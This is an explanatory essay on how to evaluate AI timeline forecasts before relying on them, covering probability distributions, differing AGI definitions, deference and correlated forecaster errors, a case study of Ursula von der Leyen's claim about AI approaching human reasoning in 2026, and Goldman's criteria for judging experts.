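# Checking AI timeline forecasts before acting on them

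## What a timeline forecast says and what can be checked

An AI timeline is a forecast of when artificial intelligence will reach a stated level of ability. People most often ask about artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that does most economically valuable work at least as well as people. Company heads, academics, think tanks and forecasting websites all publish timelines, with dates for AGI ranging from 2027 to mid-century and beyond. Others use these dates to plan. A student wondering whether a five-year doctorate will be useful in time needs some view of when advanced AI will arrive, and so does a foundation choosing between quick and slow projects. Few people outside the field can spend months building their own forecast, so most use someone else's.

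Almost everyone relies on weather forecasts, which meteorologists can check by comparing thousands of past forecasts with the weather that followed. Nobody can yet do the same for AGI, so a person who relies on someone else's AGI date has to look at how the forecaster arrived at it.

### Why a timeline is a distribution

Since nobody knows the arrival date, a complete timeline spreads probability over many years. It can be written as a function F(t), the probability that the stated level of AI exists by year t. F rises with t but need not reach 100%, because a forecaster may think the event might never happen. The median date is when F passes 50%, and the mode is the most likely arrival year.

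A forecast's most likely year, its median and the ends of its 80% interval can be years apart. Daniel Kokotajlo, a forecaster at the research group AI Futures Project, co-wrote *AI 2027*, a widely read 2025 scenario of very fast AI progress. The philosopher Toby Ord's *Broad Timelines* (Forethought, 2026) reproduces Kokotajlo's distribution for when AI will be at least as good as top human experts at virtually all cognitive tasks. The most likely year is 2028, but Kokotajlo gives only a 27% chance of arrival by then. His median is 2030. His 80% interval, which leaves out the earliest 10% and the latest 10% of the probability, runs from 2027 to some point after 2050. It is accurate to report the median as "2030", or four years from 2026, but Ord expects almost everyone who hears "four years" to understand something like three to five.

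A plan usually depends on a different point on the curve. If a project will take h years to have an effect, the relevant number is F(now + h), the chance that transformative AI arrives before then. Ord gives the example of writing a book, which he thinks needs about five years to have a real effect. He puts the chance that transformative AI arrives within five years at about one in five, so the book has roughly a four-in-five chance of having its effect first. He could not have worked that out from his median of 2038 alone, or from the statement that AI could come within five years.

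The median also moves later as time passes without such a system, even if the forecaster's view of how AI develops stays the same. Ord divides Kokotajlo's distribution by American presidential terms: 28% for the current term, 35% for the next, 13% for the one after and 24% for everything later. If the current term ends in January 2029 without such a system, the remaining 72% is rescaled to 100%, and the new median is the date by which half of it, or 36 of the original percentage points, is covered. The next term covers 35 of those points, so the median falls just after that term ends, in early 2033, about three years later than before.

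After Kokotajlo and his colleagues released a new forecasting model, several newspapers reported that the forecasters had pushed back their predictions. AI Futures Project's reply, *Clarifying how our AI timelines forecasts have changed since AI 2027* (January 2026), says that the *Guardian*, the *Independent*, the *Washington Post* and the *Daily Mirror* exaggerated the change by comparing an old mode with the new model's output at median settings. It says they also mistook a chart that used one forecaster's settings for another forecaster's view. The forecasters accept some of the blame, since they had not prominently displayed their old medians or their new mode.

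A forecast's conditions get lost even more easily than its spread. The *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) makes its forecasts on the condition that development goes as fast as is technically feasible. If a government slows training runs or a company pauses them, that condition is no longer met, but a reader who has only the year would count the delay as an error in the forecast.

### What is supposed to arrive

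Two forecasters may use "AGI" to refer to different events. Demis Hassabis, who heads Google DeepMind, told an interviewer in October 2026 that he expects AGI in two to three years. He means a system with the full range of human cognitive abilities, and he has proposed testing for it by training a system only on what people knew by 1911 and seeing whether it derives general relativity. Dario Amodei, the head of the AI company Anthropic, has given a similar window for AI that is better than almost all humans at almost all tasks. Free Press Journal's *'It's Soon': AI Mastermind Demis Hassabis Now Expects AGI Within Three Years* (2026) reports both forecasts and adds that agreement between them does not make them correct. The two forecasts may not even agree, since a system could meet one of these standards without meeting the other.

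Transformative AI is AI that changes society on the scale of the industrial revolution. Unlike a skill-based definition of AGI, this definition specifies an effect and leaves open which skills produce it. Slow adoption can therefore delay transformative AI, but not AGI defined by skill, for years after machines have acquired the relevant abilities.

Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues (2026), in *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis*, a review for the American policy research organisation RAND, separate three events that forecasts often run together:

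- Capability: a system with the ability exists for the first time, probably inside the company that built it.
- Deployment: people use that ability widely, in products and in ordinary work.
- Social effect: productivity, employment or the balance of power between states changes by a measurable amount.

The gaps between these events can be long. In American manufacturing, productivity rose across the sector two to four decades after factories first adopted electricity. Software spreads faster (ChatGPT had 100 million users within two months), and very capable AI might help with its own adoption, so Sarma and colleagues warn against assuming that the old gaps will recur. Still, a computer scientist who predicts AGI by 2030 and an economist who predicts no large effect on jobs before 2045 could both be right. Someone who works on preventing the misuse of dangerous systems needs the date of the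 first event, while someone planning a retraining programme can work mostly from the date of the third.

Even the first event is hard to define precisely. Alex Turner, a former Google DeepMind researcher quoted in NDTV's *Superintelligent AI Could Be A Year Away*, calls AI abilities "spiky" because systems already exceed people in much of mathematics but still fall short on some matters of common sense. Ord compares AGI to a cloud on a mountainside, which hikers can see clearly from below but can hardly locate once the mist begins. He thinks the concept is still useful for planning from a distance. It is less useful for deciding afterwards who was right, so a forecaster has to write down resolution criteria, the conditions under which a question counts as answered.

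### Whose opinion a timeline is

People who state a timeline may be reporting their own analysis, or what they believe after hearing everyone else. Contributors to the Effective Altruism Forum, a discussion site for people who try to do good by evidence and argument, call a belief formed without deferring to others an "independent impression" and one that allows for that deference an "all-things-considered belief". According to another copy of the forum's entry, Gregory Lewis arrived at the same distinction separately and called the two "credence by my lights" and "credence all things considered".

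An independent impression can take account of other people's arguments, but not of the mere fact that they hold a view. Suppose a researcher's own reading of the evidence gives a median of 2045, and most of the specialists she respects say 2032. She might reasonably settle on 2036 and plan her career by that. But in a discussion it is more useful for her to report 2045, because that gives the others information they do not have. The entry on sharing impressions in *EA Concepts* makes the same case for groups in general, on the grounds that members who report only their adjusted views don't share what each of them has seen.

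Deference means adopting an estimate because its author is more likely to be right. Someone who defers can name that author and give a reason for trusting them, whereas someone who merely repeats an estimate can do neither. They say "2030" because they have heard it often, and the next listener counts them as one more person who believes it. This produces an information cascade, in which agreement grows without new evidence.

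Simple statistics shows how much a cascade can mislead. Let each of n forecasters make an error with variance σ², and let any two errors have correlation ρ. The error of their average then has variance

σ² × [ρ + (1 − ρ)/n].

Averaging the forecasts of ten people whose errors are independent (ρ = 0) cuts the variance to a tenth of a single forecaster's. If the ten have mostly read the same two reports and ρ is 0.8, the variance falls only to 82%, and adding a thousand more forecasters would still leave it above 80%.

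### How forecasters produce a date

Most published timelines come from one of five methods. Survey researchers ask AI experts for dates or probabilities. Forecasting platforms such as Metaculus combine the predictions of many participants and reward accuracy. Base-rate forecasters start from how often comparable events have happened, such as how often a research field has reached a goal it set itself. Trend forecasters extrapolate from past measurements, such as the length of tasks that AI systems can complete. Input modellers estimate how much computing power and algorithmic progress a given ability requires, and when developers will have that much.

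In their review, Sarma and colleagues rate trends in computing power and investment as highly robust signals and specific dates as weak ones. They base these ratings on how consistent and independent a signal is, and do not claim that a robust signal predicts the year of arrival. They also give weight to surveys, markets and models all having moved towards earlier dates over the past five years. Language models drafted most of the review's prose, and researchers checked it.

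### Two senses of verification

Verifying a forecast can mean examining its basis or finding out whether it came true. Anyone with the patience can examine the basis now by reading the original statement, rerunning the model, and looking for errors in the data. Finding out whether the forecast came true means waiting for the event or for the date to pass. By then, people who used the forecast to plan a doctorate or a grant will have finished the degree or spent the money.

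A forecast based on a faulty spreadsheet can still name the right year by luck. A single outcome also cannot show that a probability was wrong. If a careful forecaster gives many events a 27% chance, about a quarter of them will happen. Calibration, the match between stated probabilities and how often such events happen, can only be checked over many resolved forecasts, and there are none for AGI. An error in the basis of a forecast therefore does not prove its date wrong, but it removes a reason to believe the date, and the reader should rely on whatever the other evidence supports.

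Some forecasts, as written, can't be checked in the second way. The investor Nathan Benaich ended the predictions in his *State of AI Report 2026* with "AGI 2027", but he gave no definition to judge it by, as Lee (2026) points out in *AGI 2027 예측은 채점될까*. Other people can sometimes fix such a forecast by supplying a definition. Anthropic has predicted "powerful AI" by late 2026 or early 2027. In Redwood Research's *What's up with Anthropic predicting AGI by early 2027?*, an outside researcher defined this precisely enough for events to confirm or refute the prediction, and put the chance at about 6% on that definition. Anthropic could object to his wording, but the disagreement would then be about a specific definition.

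### Questions for a check

Readers can check the basis of a forecast by asking seven questions. Some take much more effort to answer than others, and few readers will need all seven for one decision.

1. *Where did the number come from?* The check is to follow it back to the person who first gave it and compare the wording. Inc. Russia reported in November 2026 that Shane Legg, a co-founder of Google DeepMind, had raised his probability of AGI by 2028 from 50% to 65%, without giving his definition of AGI. The speaker's purpose belongs here too. Hassabis has acknowledged, according to Tom's Guide's *Google's AI chief says human-level AI could arrive by 2028* (2026), that he meant some of his urgent language to make governments and the public take AI more seriously. That is no admission that he shaded his dates, but it is a reason to look for his arguments.

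2. *Are its sources independent?* Five articles that quote one model amount to one source. The same doubt applies to whole methods. Sarma and colleagues treat surveys, markets and models as independent when they move in the same direction, and elsewhere in their review they warn that forecasters and AI companies share social networks and incentives, which can correlate their errors.

3. *What exactly did the forecaster answer?* The reader needs the definition, the resolution criteria and any conditions. Careful authors slip here as well. Sarma and colleagues describe "high-level machine intelligence", a standard survey term, in one place as machines that outperform humans at every task and in another as systems that do most human professions as well as a typical person. Those are very different bars, and survey medians can move by decades with the wording.

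4. *How has the forecaster done before?* Benaich marks his own predictions each year, and Lee reports two of last year's ten as right, five as partly right and three as wrong. This is more than most forecasters offer. It is evidence of skill at twelve-month questions about the AI industry, and such skill may not carry over to AGI.

5. *Do the inputs and measurements hold?* A trend line is worth no more than the test scores beneath it. In one study that Sarma and colleagues cite, GPT-4 correctly guessed missing answer options in a well-known multiple-choice exam 57% of the time, which suggests that it may have met the questions in training.

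6. *Does the structure of the model drive the result?* A sensitivity analysis changes one input at a time and records how far the date moves. A back-test runs the method on past data to see whether it would have predicted what followed. If the date barely responds to the data and swings with the choice of curve, the modeller's assumption is doing the work. These checks take the most skill, and Sarma and colleagues, who want independent teams to carry them out routinely, found no systematic replication of the leading models based on computing power.

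7. *Would a different answer change the decision?* This question costs least and can make the others unnecessary. Sarma and colleagues see little practical difference for government planners between AGI in 2027 and AGI in 2030, and they list investments, such as technical expertise and the capacity to test AI systems, that pay off in either case. For a student choosing between a one-year course and a five-year doctorate, the same three years could settle the matter. She can try the decision with an early date and a late one before she examines anybody's model. If she would choose the doctorate both times, she can leave the model alone.

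## The European Commission's claim that AI would approach human reasoning in 2026

The European Commission proposes the European Union's laws and long-term budget, so its view of when advanced AI will arrive could affect a great deal of public money. In a speech on 20 May 2025, its president, Ursula von der Leyen, said that when officials negotiated the current budget, "we thought AI would only approach human reasoning around 2050". They now expected it "already next year". The expected date had moved about 24 years earlier in roughly five years, and she gave no source for either date. A civil liberties group asked the Commission for its evidence, and the reply led more than 200 scientists and scholars to call for a retraction.

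### What the date was for

Von der Leyen was arguing for a more flexible budget. The EU plans its spending seven years at a time, and according to the *Speech by President von der Leyen at the Annual EU Budget Conference* (2025), officials had allocated 90% of the current budget from the start, under the conditions of 2019 and 2020. Less than 4% was flexible. She gave AI as her first example of a change that planners had not foreseen, and storms, floods and heatwaves as her second.

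Straight after giving the date for AI, she said it was "simply impossible" to determine where innovation would lead by the end of the next budget, which is odd alongside a confident forecast for the following year. Her argument did not need the forecast. She could have made much the same case with the floods alone, and if expectations about a technology can move by decades in five years, a rigid seven-year plan is risky whether AI approaches human reasoning in 2026 or in 2046.

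### What the Commission disclosed

The Irish Council for Civil Liberties (ICCL), which campaigns on technology and human rights, filed a request for the documents behind the statement. The Commission took about three months to answer, according to L'Indipendente's *La Commissione Europea si allinea ufficialmente alla voce delle Big Tech* (2025). It cited the professional knowledge of its own staff and the scientific literature, and it named four people:

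- Yoshua Bengio, a professor at the University of Montreal and winner of the Turing Award, computing's highest prize
- Dario Amodei, head of Anthropic
- Jensen Huang, head of the chip company Nvidia
- Sam Altman, head of OpenAI

Combs reports in *Ursula von der Leyen urged to retract AI comments on superintelligence* that the Commission also supplied quotations. Neither article includes what the four had said, though a reader would need their words to judge whether von der Leyen had represented them fairly. Her claim could differ greatly from theirs, since a system could approach human reasoning and still fall well short of the AI that Amodei has forecast, which would beat almost all humans at almost all tasks. "Next year" also leaves out the later part of Anthropic's window, which runs into early 2027.

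At least one link in the Commission's reply came from ChatGPT, OpenAI's chatbot, and the ICCL complained to the European Ombudsman, who investigates maladministration in EU bodies. In RTÉ's *ICCL files complaint against European Commission over use of ChatGPT*, a Commission spokesperson answers that staff use AI in their daily work and that "there is always human oversight". For tracing the forecast, it matters more when the Commission collected its sources, which the link does not show. An official may have asked the chatbot for supporting quotations after the ICCL's request arrived, in which case the list shows how the Commission defended the date, and the speechwriters may never have seen it. But the official may equally have used the chatbot to find a statement that the speechwriters had relied on from the beginning.

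### The scientists' letter

On 10 November 2025 the ICCL published an open letter to von der Leyen from 73 scientists in Europe, the UK and North America (MLex, *European Commission asked by 73 scientists to withdraw 'AI hype' statement*, 2025). A week later, more than 200 people had signed it (Shrishak and Birhane, *AI Hype Is Steering EU Policy Off Course*, 2025). Kris Shrishak, who works for the ICCL, was one of them. The signatories' fields include cognitive science, computer science, ethics, psychology and sociology (CADE, *Scientists urge European Commission to retract "unscientific" AI claims*). The signatories asked von der Leyen to retract the statement, examine other claims about AI products rigorously, and ensure the Commission gets independent scientific advice.

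*AI a velká očekávání (4)*, by peberanek, reproduces a long extract from the critics' argument. They call the statement "unscientific and inaccurate" and trace it to Amodei, Huang and Altman, whose claims they describe as marketing driven by profit and ideology. Their strongest point is that the Commission regulates AI companies and buys AI systems, so its staff have to be able to judge what those companies claim. A president who repeats the companies' predictions without an independent check makes that harder, even if the predictions prove correct.

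Other parts of the letter are weaker. The signatories name the three executives but leave out Bengio, the staff's own knowledge and the scientific literature. Bengio does not run an AI company, so it is hard to accuse him of marketing, although being on the list does not show that he supported the 2026 date. The signatories also called the statement inaccurate before 2026 had begun. They contrast the executives' claims with "empirical evidence and formal proof", but nobody can formally prove a forecast about a new technology, including a forecast that AI would *not* approach human reasoning in 2026.

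They also warn of a speculative bubble in AI. They may be right, but that has little bearing on the date. Negele, Juijn and colleagues (2025), in *Europe and the Geopolitics of AGI*, report that some participants in the debate think a crash is compatible with fairly early AGI, since the internet still changed society after the dotcom bubble burst.

### How "approach" became "reach"

The Commission did not defend the date. In RTÉ's *Scientists call on EU Commission President to withdraw AI comment*, a spokesperson says the Commission is not predicting human-level AI in 2026, only that "progress is moving faster than older forecasts suggested", and that planning should stay flexible. On a literal reading the denial is fair, because approaching human reasoning is less than reaching it. But von der Leyen did say she expected something to happen in 2026, and the spokesperson did not explain what.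 The spokesperson's claim about faster progress would have been enough for the budget speech, and it is more modest and better supported, since forecasts from surveys, markets and models had all moved towards earlier dates.

By then other people had strengthened the original statement. MLex summarizes von der Leyen as claiming that AI would "reach human-level reasoning", and Combs describes her remark as one about superintelligence, a word she did not use in the speech. Walsh (2025), in *Politicians like experts, AI has visionaries, and that’s a problem*, also writes "reach", and in a November column he places the May speech in the previous week. Enthusiasts strengthened it too. The Lifeboat Foundation puts the headline *President of European Commission expects human-level AI by 2026* above an accurate quotation. Someone who read only the headlines would think that the EU had forecast AGI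 for 2026, and might count it as another authority for an early date.

### Why nobody can score it

Von der Leyen didn't say how close AI would have to come to human reasoning to count as "approaching" it, which kinds of reasoning she meant, or whether she was comparing AI with an average adult or an expert.

The evidence from 2025, the year she spoke, was mixed. Negele and colleagues, who reviewed work published up to November 2025, report that AI models had reached gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad and beaten human experts on tests of doctoral-level science. They also report that models could miss a fourth stripe added to the Adidas logo, fell for trick questions, and could not reliably run a small vending-machine business. AI had approached human reasoning before 2026 started if judged by the mathematics and science results, but still had some way to go if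 judged by these failures. Later models may do better on every task, but the conclusion would still depend on which tasks were chosen.

To make the claim possible to check, the Commission would have had to specify a test, a human comparison group, a pass mark, a deadline, and the tools and computing power a system could use. A narrower claim would have sounded less impressive in a budget speech, but without those details nobody can show whether von der Leyen was right or, as the signatories said, "inaccurate".

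### How far to trust a company leader's date

All three executives gain when governments and investors expect powerful AI soon. Altman and Amodei have to raise money for larger and larger training runs, and Huang sells the chips. But the heads of AI companies also see systems months before the public does, and they know how much computing power they have on order. That knowledge should help much more with a forecast about the next year than with one about 2040, because next year's systems may already be in testing.

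An official can weigh the two considerations by asking how likely an executive would be to make the same announcement if it were false. Suppose she puts the chance that AI will pass some stated test next year at 20%, and an executive then announces that it will. If he would say so 90% of the time when it was true and 60% when it was false, Bayes' rule raises her estimate to about 27%. If he would say so 90% of the time in either case, she has learned nothing and should stay at 20%. A conflict of interest makes the announcement less informative, but it gives her no reason to go below 20%. Walsh similarly says that what industry figures tell politicians may or may not be true but is certainly partial.

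The three executives share an interest and much of their evidence, so their errors are probably correlated. The official would therefore learn more by asking one of them for internal test results than by collecting more predicted dates.

She could also look at published evidence that doesn't depend on anyone's private knowledge. Negele and colleagues reviewed about 300 sources for RAND Europe, a policy research institute, and the Centre for Future Generations, a think tank. They compared expert surveys, forecasting platforms and quantitative models, and looked for shortages of computing power, data or new algorithms that might stop progress. They concluded that AGI, which they define by cognitive work alone, could plausibly emerge between 2030 and 2040, or possibly earlier. Von der Leyen's milestone was vaguer and probably easier to reach, so this conclusion doesn't contradict her, but it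 shows that the Commission could have taken early AGI seriously without relying on a date from anyone who sells AI.

The Commission has people who could do such work. Its AI Office employs more than 140 staff, over 40 of them in an AI safety unit, according to Agence Europe's *40 of 140 staff members of European Commission’s AI Office*. These figures are more recent than the speech and do not show whether anyone in the office checked the sentence beforehand.

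### Whether any decision depended on it

No public evidence ties a particular EU spending or policy decision to the 2026 date. Some of the most likely candidates came before the speech. Von der Leyen had announced €200 billion of AI investment at a summit in Paris three months earlier, according to Science|Business' *Europe must stop chasing US technology hype cycles*. The AI Continent Action Plan, in which the Commission anticipates a leap "towards Artificial General Intelligence" from the next generation of models, dates from April 2025. Both suggest that the Commission already expected fast progress, so the speech may have reflected an existing belief rather than started a new policy.

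The July 2025 budget proposal followed the speech's main recommendation. The *Statement by President von der Leyen on the next long-term EU budget* presents the €2 trillion plan for 2028 to 2034 as "more flexible", with more money for responding to events. But she had reasons other than the AI forecast for wanting flexibility. Euronews (2025) describes the proposal as strongly shaped by her first term, and in the May speech she had recalled how officials stretched the old budget to deal with the pandemic, floods, an earthquake and the invasion of Ukraine. She would probably still have proposed a flexible budget if her advisers had told her that AI would approach human reasoning in 2035 instead of 2026.

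Shrishak and Birhane argue that speculation about AGI is already costing taxpayers money. They cite the Commission's in-house AI tool (about €7 million over three years), a plan to triple Europe's data-centre capacity within five to seven years, and the "AI first" policy in the Commission's *Apply AI Strategy* (2025), under which organisations consider AI as a possible solution whenever they make strategic decisions. They also cite nearly €200 million in cloud contracts, but the Commission paid that money between 2020 and 2024. All of these may be bad policies, but Shrishak and Birhane do not trace any of them to the date in the speech. A government could adopt any of them because it thinks today's AI is useful, without any view on when machines will reason like people.

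## Whom people rely on for their timelines

The Irish Council for Civil Liberties asked the European Commission for the source of its AI timeline, and the Commission named four people. Most people with a timeline have never had to say where it came from, and some would find that they had picked it up in conversation. In *Deference on AI timelines* (2023), Sam Clarke reports an attempt to find out whom people defer to.

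### A survey of 91 forum users

Clarke had noticed that many people in effective altruism and AI safety could say when they expected AGI, but few said how they had arrived at the date. If only a small fraction had worked out their own view, people might be treating each other's dates as independent evidence when all of them came from the same, say, ten people. To learn who these people were, Clarke opened a survey in October 2022 to users of the Effective Altruism Forum and LessWrong, a related site about reasoning and AI. Respondents ranked the three sources they deferred to most on AI timelines.

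The two most common answers were the respondents themselves, meaning that they relied on an independent impression, and Ajeya Cotra. Cotra worked at the grant-maker Open Philanthropy and had written a long report estimating when developers could afford to train transformative AI. Each of these two answers came up at least twice as often as any other. Four people followed:

- Daniel Kokotajlo, who had suggested the survey to Clarke
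- Paul Christiano, who researches how to make AI systems do what their developers intend
- Eliezer Yudkowsky, a founder of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) and one of the first to argue that AI could kill everyone
- Holden Karnofsky, who helped to run Open Philanthropy

Respondents named each of these four about twice as often as anyone further down the list. Clarke also weighted the count, giving three points for a first choice, two for a second and one for a third. This changed the order of some names but not the overall pattern.

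Some of these sources depend on similar assumptions or arguments, so Clarke also counted them in groups. He put Cotra, her report, Christiano and Karnofsky in one group, and Yudkowsky and MIRI in another. A respondent who listed Cotra, Christiano and Karnofsky may therefore have been relying on little more than one line of argument.

Anyone could take part, so the 91 respondents may not represent forum users in general, let alone everyone who plans around AI. Three ranked names also don't show whether a respondent gave the first one 90% of the weight or 40%. Respondents also decided for themselves how much work makes a view their own, and some may have overstated their independence because both forums admire people who think independently. One participant could not remember claiming an independent view but thought it likely. They said they had really held a mix of confusion, disagreements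 with other people's methods, and beliefs absorbed from the people around them.

The results support a weaker version of Clarke's worry. A handful of people greatly influenced this group's timelines, though respondents also named a fair variety of other sources. The survey could not show how much the most influential people had influenced one another.

The survey is also out of date. Respondents answered shortly before OpenAI released ChatGPT and more than two years before *AI 2027*, and nobody seems to have repeated it. In February 2026 the organisers of a summit on threats to humanity's survival asked 59 attendees by what year they thought there was a 50% chance of AGI. The middle half of the answers fell between 2031 and 2036. But the organisers did not ask whose forecasts the attendees had used, so the narrow range could reflect 59 separate assessments or far fewer.

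### How agreement grows without evidence

An information cascade can start even when everyone is sensible. Suppose people take turns publicly predicting whether AGI will arrive before or after 2040. Each has a private hunch that is right two times in three, and hears the earlier speakers' predictions but not their reasons.

1. The first speaker follows her hunch and says "before".
2. The second speaker also has a hunch for "before" and says so. If his hunch had been for "after", the two hunches would have cancelled out and he would have gone with his own.
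3. The third speaker has a hunch for "after". But she can tell that both earlier speakers had hunches for "before", and two hunches outweigh one, so she says "before".
4. The fourth speaker learns nothing from the third, because she would have said "before" whatever her hunch was. He is in the same position as she was, and so is everyone after him.

By the hundredth speaker the group is unanimous, but its agreement rests on only two hunches. The first two hunches are both right with probability 4/9 and both wrong with probability 1/9. If they differ, the process starts again with the next two speakers. The group therefore settles on the wrong answer one time in five. If 101 people had each voted on their own hunch by secret ballot, the majority would have been wrong less than one time in a thousand.

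Real discussions usually go better than this, since people can give reasons and probabilities, not just a one-word answer. But if someone says only "my median is 2032", listeners can't tell whether the date is the speaker's own hunch or copied from someone else.

Listeners can also mislead themselves by counting the same evidence twice. Suppose a reader gives AGI by 2035 a 20% chance, or odds of 1 to 4. She then reads a careful report that predicts it, and judges that she would be three times as likely to see such a report if the prediction were true as if it were false. Her odds rise to 3 to 4, or 43%. Two colleagues then tell her they also expect AGI by 2035. If she treats each of them as another report of the same strength, her odds rise to 27 to 4, or 87%. But if both colleagues based their view only on the report she read, she should have stayed at 43%. If she then tells them she is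 at 87%, they may raise their own estimates too.

People who heard a forecast through several others may also keep repeating it for years after the forecaster changes her mind, even if she publishes a new date immediately.

### How many forecasts a group really has

*Limits for the Precision and Value of Information from Dependent Sources* (Clemen and Winkler, 1985) models sources whose errors are related and shows that together they are equivalent to a smaller number of independent sources. *How Many Forecasters Do You Really Have?* (1991) is a later note on this result.

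For equally accurate forecasters, the answer follows from the earlier formula for the error variance of an average, σ² × [ρ + (1 − ρ)/n], where ρ is the correlation between any two errors. The average of m independent forecasters would have a variance of σ²/m. Setting the two equal and solving for m gives the effective number of forecasters:

effective number = n / (1 + (n − 1)ρ).

With ten forecasters and a correlation of 0.6, the effective number is 10 / 6.4, or about 1.6. As n grows, this number approaches but never exceeds 1/ρ.

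| Correlation between errors | 10 forecasters | 100 forecasters | Upper limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10 | 100 | none |
| 0.2 | 3.6 | 4.8 | 5 |
| 0.6 | 1.6 | 1.7 | 1.7 |
| 0.9 | 1.1 | 1.1 | 1.1 |

Clemen and Winkler point out that the value of each extra source can fall very quickly. If forecasters' errors have a correlation of 0.6, ten forecasters are equivalent to about 1.6 independent ones, and going from ten to a hundred adds only about a tenth of an independent forecaster. Adding one equally accurate forecaster whose errors are unrelated to the others' would raise the total to about 2.6, as long as the reader gives that forecaster proper weight instead of weighting all eleven equally. Someone who has read three forecasts based on computing power would therefore probably learn more from one that uses a different method than from a fourth of the same kind.

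The 0.6 is only an example. Nobody can measure the correlation for AGI forecasts yet, because nobody knows the errors. It is also unlikely to be the same for every pair of people, since two people in the same Clarke group probably share more mistakes than two people in different groups.

The correlation in the formula is between forecasters' errors, so agreement alone does not show that it is high. Ten people may agree because each has read the evidence correctly. *Combining Overlapping Information* deals with experts whose opinions are dependent because they share information. This is usually the case with AI, where most forecasters see the same test results and the same figures for chips and spending. They are right to use this information, but a reader who combines their forecasts should count it only once.

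### The case for relying on someone else

Hardly anyone could form an AI timeline without deferring to others, because they would have to learn machine learning, build their own model of future progress and ignore every existing forecast. Nobody seriously recommends this, and a beginner who tried it might well produce a forecast that was consistent but absurd. On most questions, someone with better judgement has already spent far more time, which is why people rely on doctors and lawyers. Combined forecasts have also often been more accurate than individual ones, including those of clever people who expected to do better. A newcomer who disagrees with a good combined forecast is therefore more likely to have missed something than to have found something new.

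People can also adopt a date to work together. If the head of a research group decides to plan for AGI by 2030, a member who expects it in 2045 can reasonably work to the group's date without believing it. This becomes a problem when members forget that 2030 was a planning assumption and repeat it outside the group as their own forecast.

How much effort to put into forming an independent view depends on how it will be used. Someone who needs a rough date for a single decision, and has no plans to work on AI, loses little by using someone else's estimate. A researcher whose choice of projects over the next ten years will depend on timelines has much more to gain from learning the arguments, even if she ends up with the same date.

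### What blind deference costs

People who defer to experts still have to choose which experts, and that requires a judgement about what kind of knowledge predicts AI progress. A person who follows forecasters with good records is giving most weight to calibration. Someone who follows company heads is relying on inside information, and someone who follows machine-learning professors is relying on technical knowledge, though many professors have spent little time on forecasting. Informed people choose differently. Epoch, a research group that studies trends in AI, gave more weight than Clarke's respondents did to the forecasting platform Metaculus and to a team of forecasters called Samotsvety, and less to Cotra. A person who refuses to judge which kind of knowledge matters, on the grounds that all the forecasters know more than she does, has no better way to choose among them than at random.

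A borrowed date is also hard to update for someone who doesn't know the reasoning behind it. Suppose she plans around a forecast of 2035, and then a new system does unexpectedly well on long programming tasks. If she doesn't know why the forecaster said 2035, she can't work out whether this result should change the date. She has to wait for the forecaster to publish again, and until then she can't tell whether her plans are out of date.

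An aggregate forecast works because its members make different mistakes, so a member who copies another, or copies the aggregate itself, makes it less informative for everyone who relies on it. The good record of aggregates is weaker evidence for trusting a group of forum users who have all read the same report, since the aggregates with that record may have had more independent members.

In *On Deference and Yudkowsky's AI Risk Estimates*, Ben Garfinkel (2022) worried that newcomers are especially likely to defer to the best-known figures without realising how widely views differ. He suspected that a decent number of people had become more frightened of AI than they needed to be, partly because they deferred too much to a few prominent thinkers, directly or through others who had done so.

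None of this shows that people should stop deferring, only that they need some way to choose whom to follow.

### Testing Goldman's criteria on timelines

In *Experts* (2001), the philosopher Alvin Goldman asks how a novice can reasonably trust one expert over a rival without first becoming an expert. He lists five kinds of evidence that might help: the experts' arguments, agreement from other experts, appraisals of their expertise, their interests and biases, and their track records.

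*Arguments.* A novice usually can't judge an expert's technical premises, such as how much computing power it would take to match a human brain. Goldman suggests that she can still compare how experts argue. If one expert answers every objection and the other leaves several unanswered, that is some evidence that the first knows more. He warns against relying on speed and polish, which skilled debaters can display without expertise. For timelines, a written exchange is therefore a better guide than a podcast. A reader can check whether a forecaster defines AGI, gives a full probability distribution and replies to the most serious criticism, even if she can't tell whether the reply succeeds.

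*Agreement from other experts.* Goldman imagines a guru whose followers believe whatever he believes. A thousand followers add nothing to the guru's opinion, even though each of them is exactly as reliable as he is. To show why, let H be the claim that AGI will arrive by 2035, and suppose that experts X and Y both believe it. The strength of their joint evidence is

[P(X believes H | H true) / P(X believes H | H false)] × [P(Y believes H | X does, H true) / P(Y believes H | X does, H false)].

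The first bracket measures how much evidence X's opinion provides, and the second measures how much Y's adds. If Y is just as likely to follow X when H is false as when it is true, the second bracket equals 1 and Y's opinion adds no evidence. This holds even if Y follows X only 40% of the time.

A second person's agreement with a forecast can count as evidence even if they took the first person's view into account. Suppose someone studied Cotra's report closely, and would have accepted its conclusion 80% of the time if it were true and 40% if it were false. Their agreement then doubles the odds that the conclusion is true. So when a second person endorses a forecast, it helps to ask what would have led them to reject it. Goldman also notes that two experts who have never influenced each other have often both been influenced by a third person, which might easily be true of people who write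 about AI timelines.

In *When experts disagree*, Coady rejects the general principle that dependent opinions add no weight, and argues that Goldman's proof rests on an illegitimate assumption. His objection has some merit, because people who defer to an expert may have chosen that expert well. If a careful researcher compares several forecasters and decides to rely on Cotra, that choice is some evidence that Cotra is reliable. But it is better to treat the choice as a recommendation of Cotra than as a second forecast, and if ten researchers chose her because she was already popular, their choices would not count as ten separate recommendations.

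*Appraisals of expertise.* Qualifications are little help in judging forecasters, because no university awards a degree in predicting AGI. A professorship in machine learning is evidence of knowing how current systems work, and a high rank on a forecasting platform is mostly evidence of skill at questions that resolve within a few years. Clarke's survey can serve as a rough appraisal by 91 people, but there is reason for caution, since some of them probably named Cotra because others already relied on her.

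*Interests and biases.* Goldman cites a 1999 study of research on new cancer drugs, which found unfavourable conclusions in 38% of studies funded by non-profit organisations and 5% of those funded by drug companies. Novices can often find out who pays an expert, so this test is one of the easiest to apply. AI company heads have obvious commercial interests, but safety organisations can also benefit from early dates, because they can raise money more easily if donors think AGI is close.

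Goldman thinks that outsiders have more trouble noticing a bias when a whole field shares it. AI safety could have such a bias even if everyone in it is honest, because of who chooses to join. People who expect AGI in 2100 have less reason to make a career of preventing its dangers, so a poll of AI safety researchers will probably lean towards early dates. Selection may also favor later dates among academics who have built careers on the limits of current AI. A reader can partly correct for this by looking for forecasters whose work would be equally valuable whether AGI arrives early or late.

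Goldman thinks track records may be a novice's best evidence about whom to trust. Few people today could work out whether there will be a solar eclipse over Santa Fe on a given day in 2130, but on that day anyone there can look up and see who was right. No one can check current AGI forecasts this way yet, so a reader has to judge forecasters by their forecasts about other things or by earlier AGI forecasts that have already failed.

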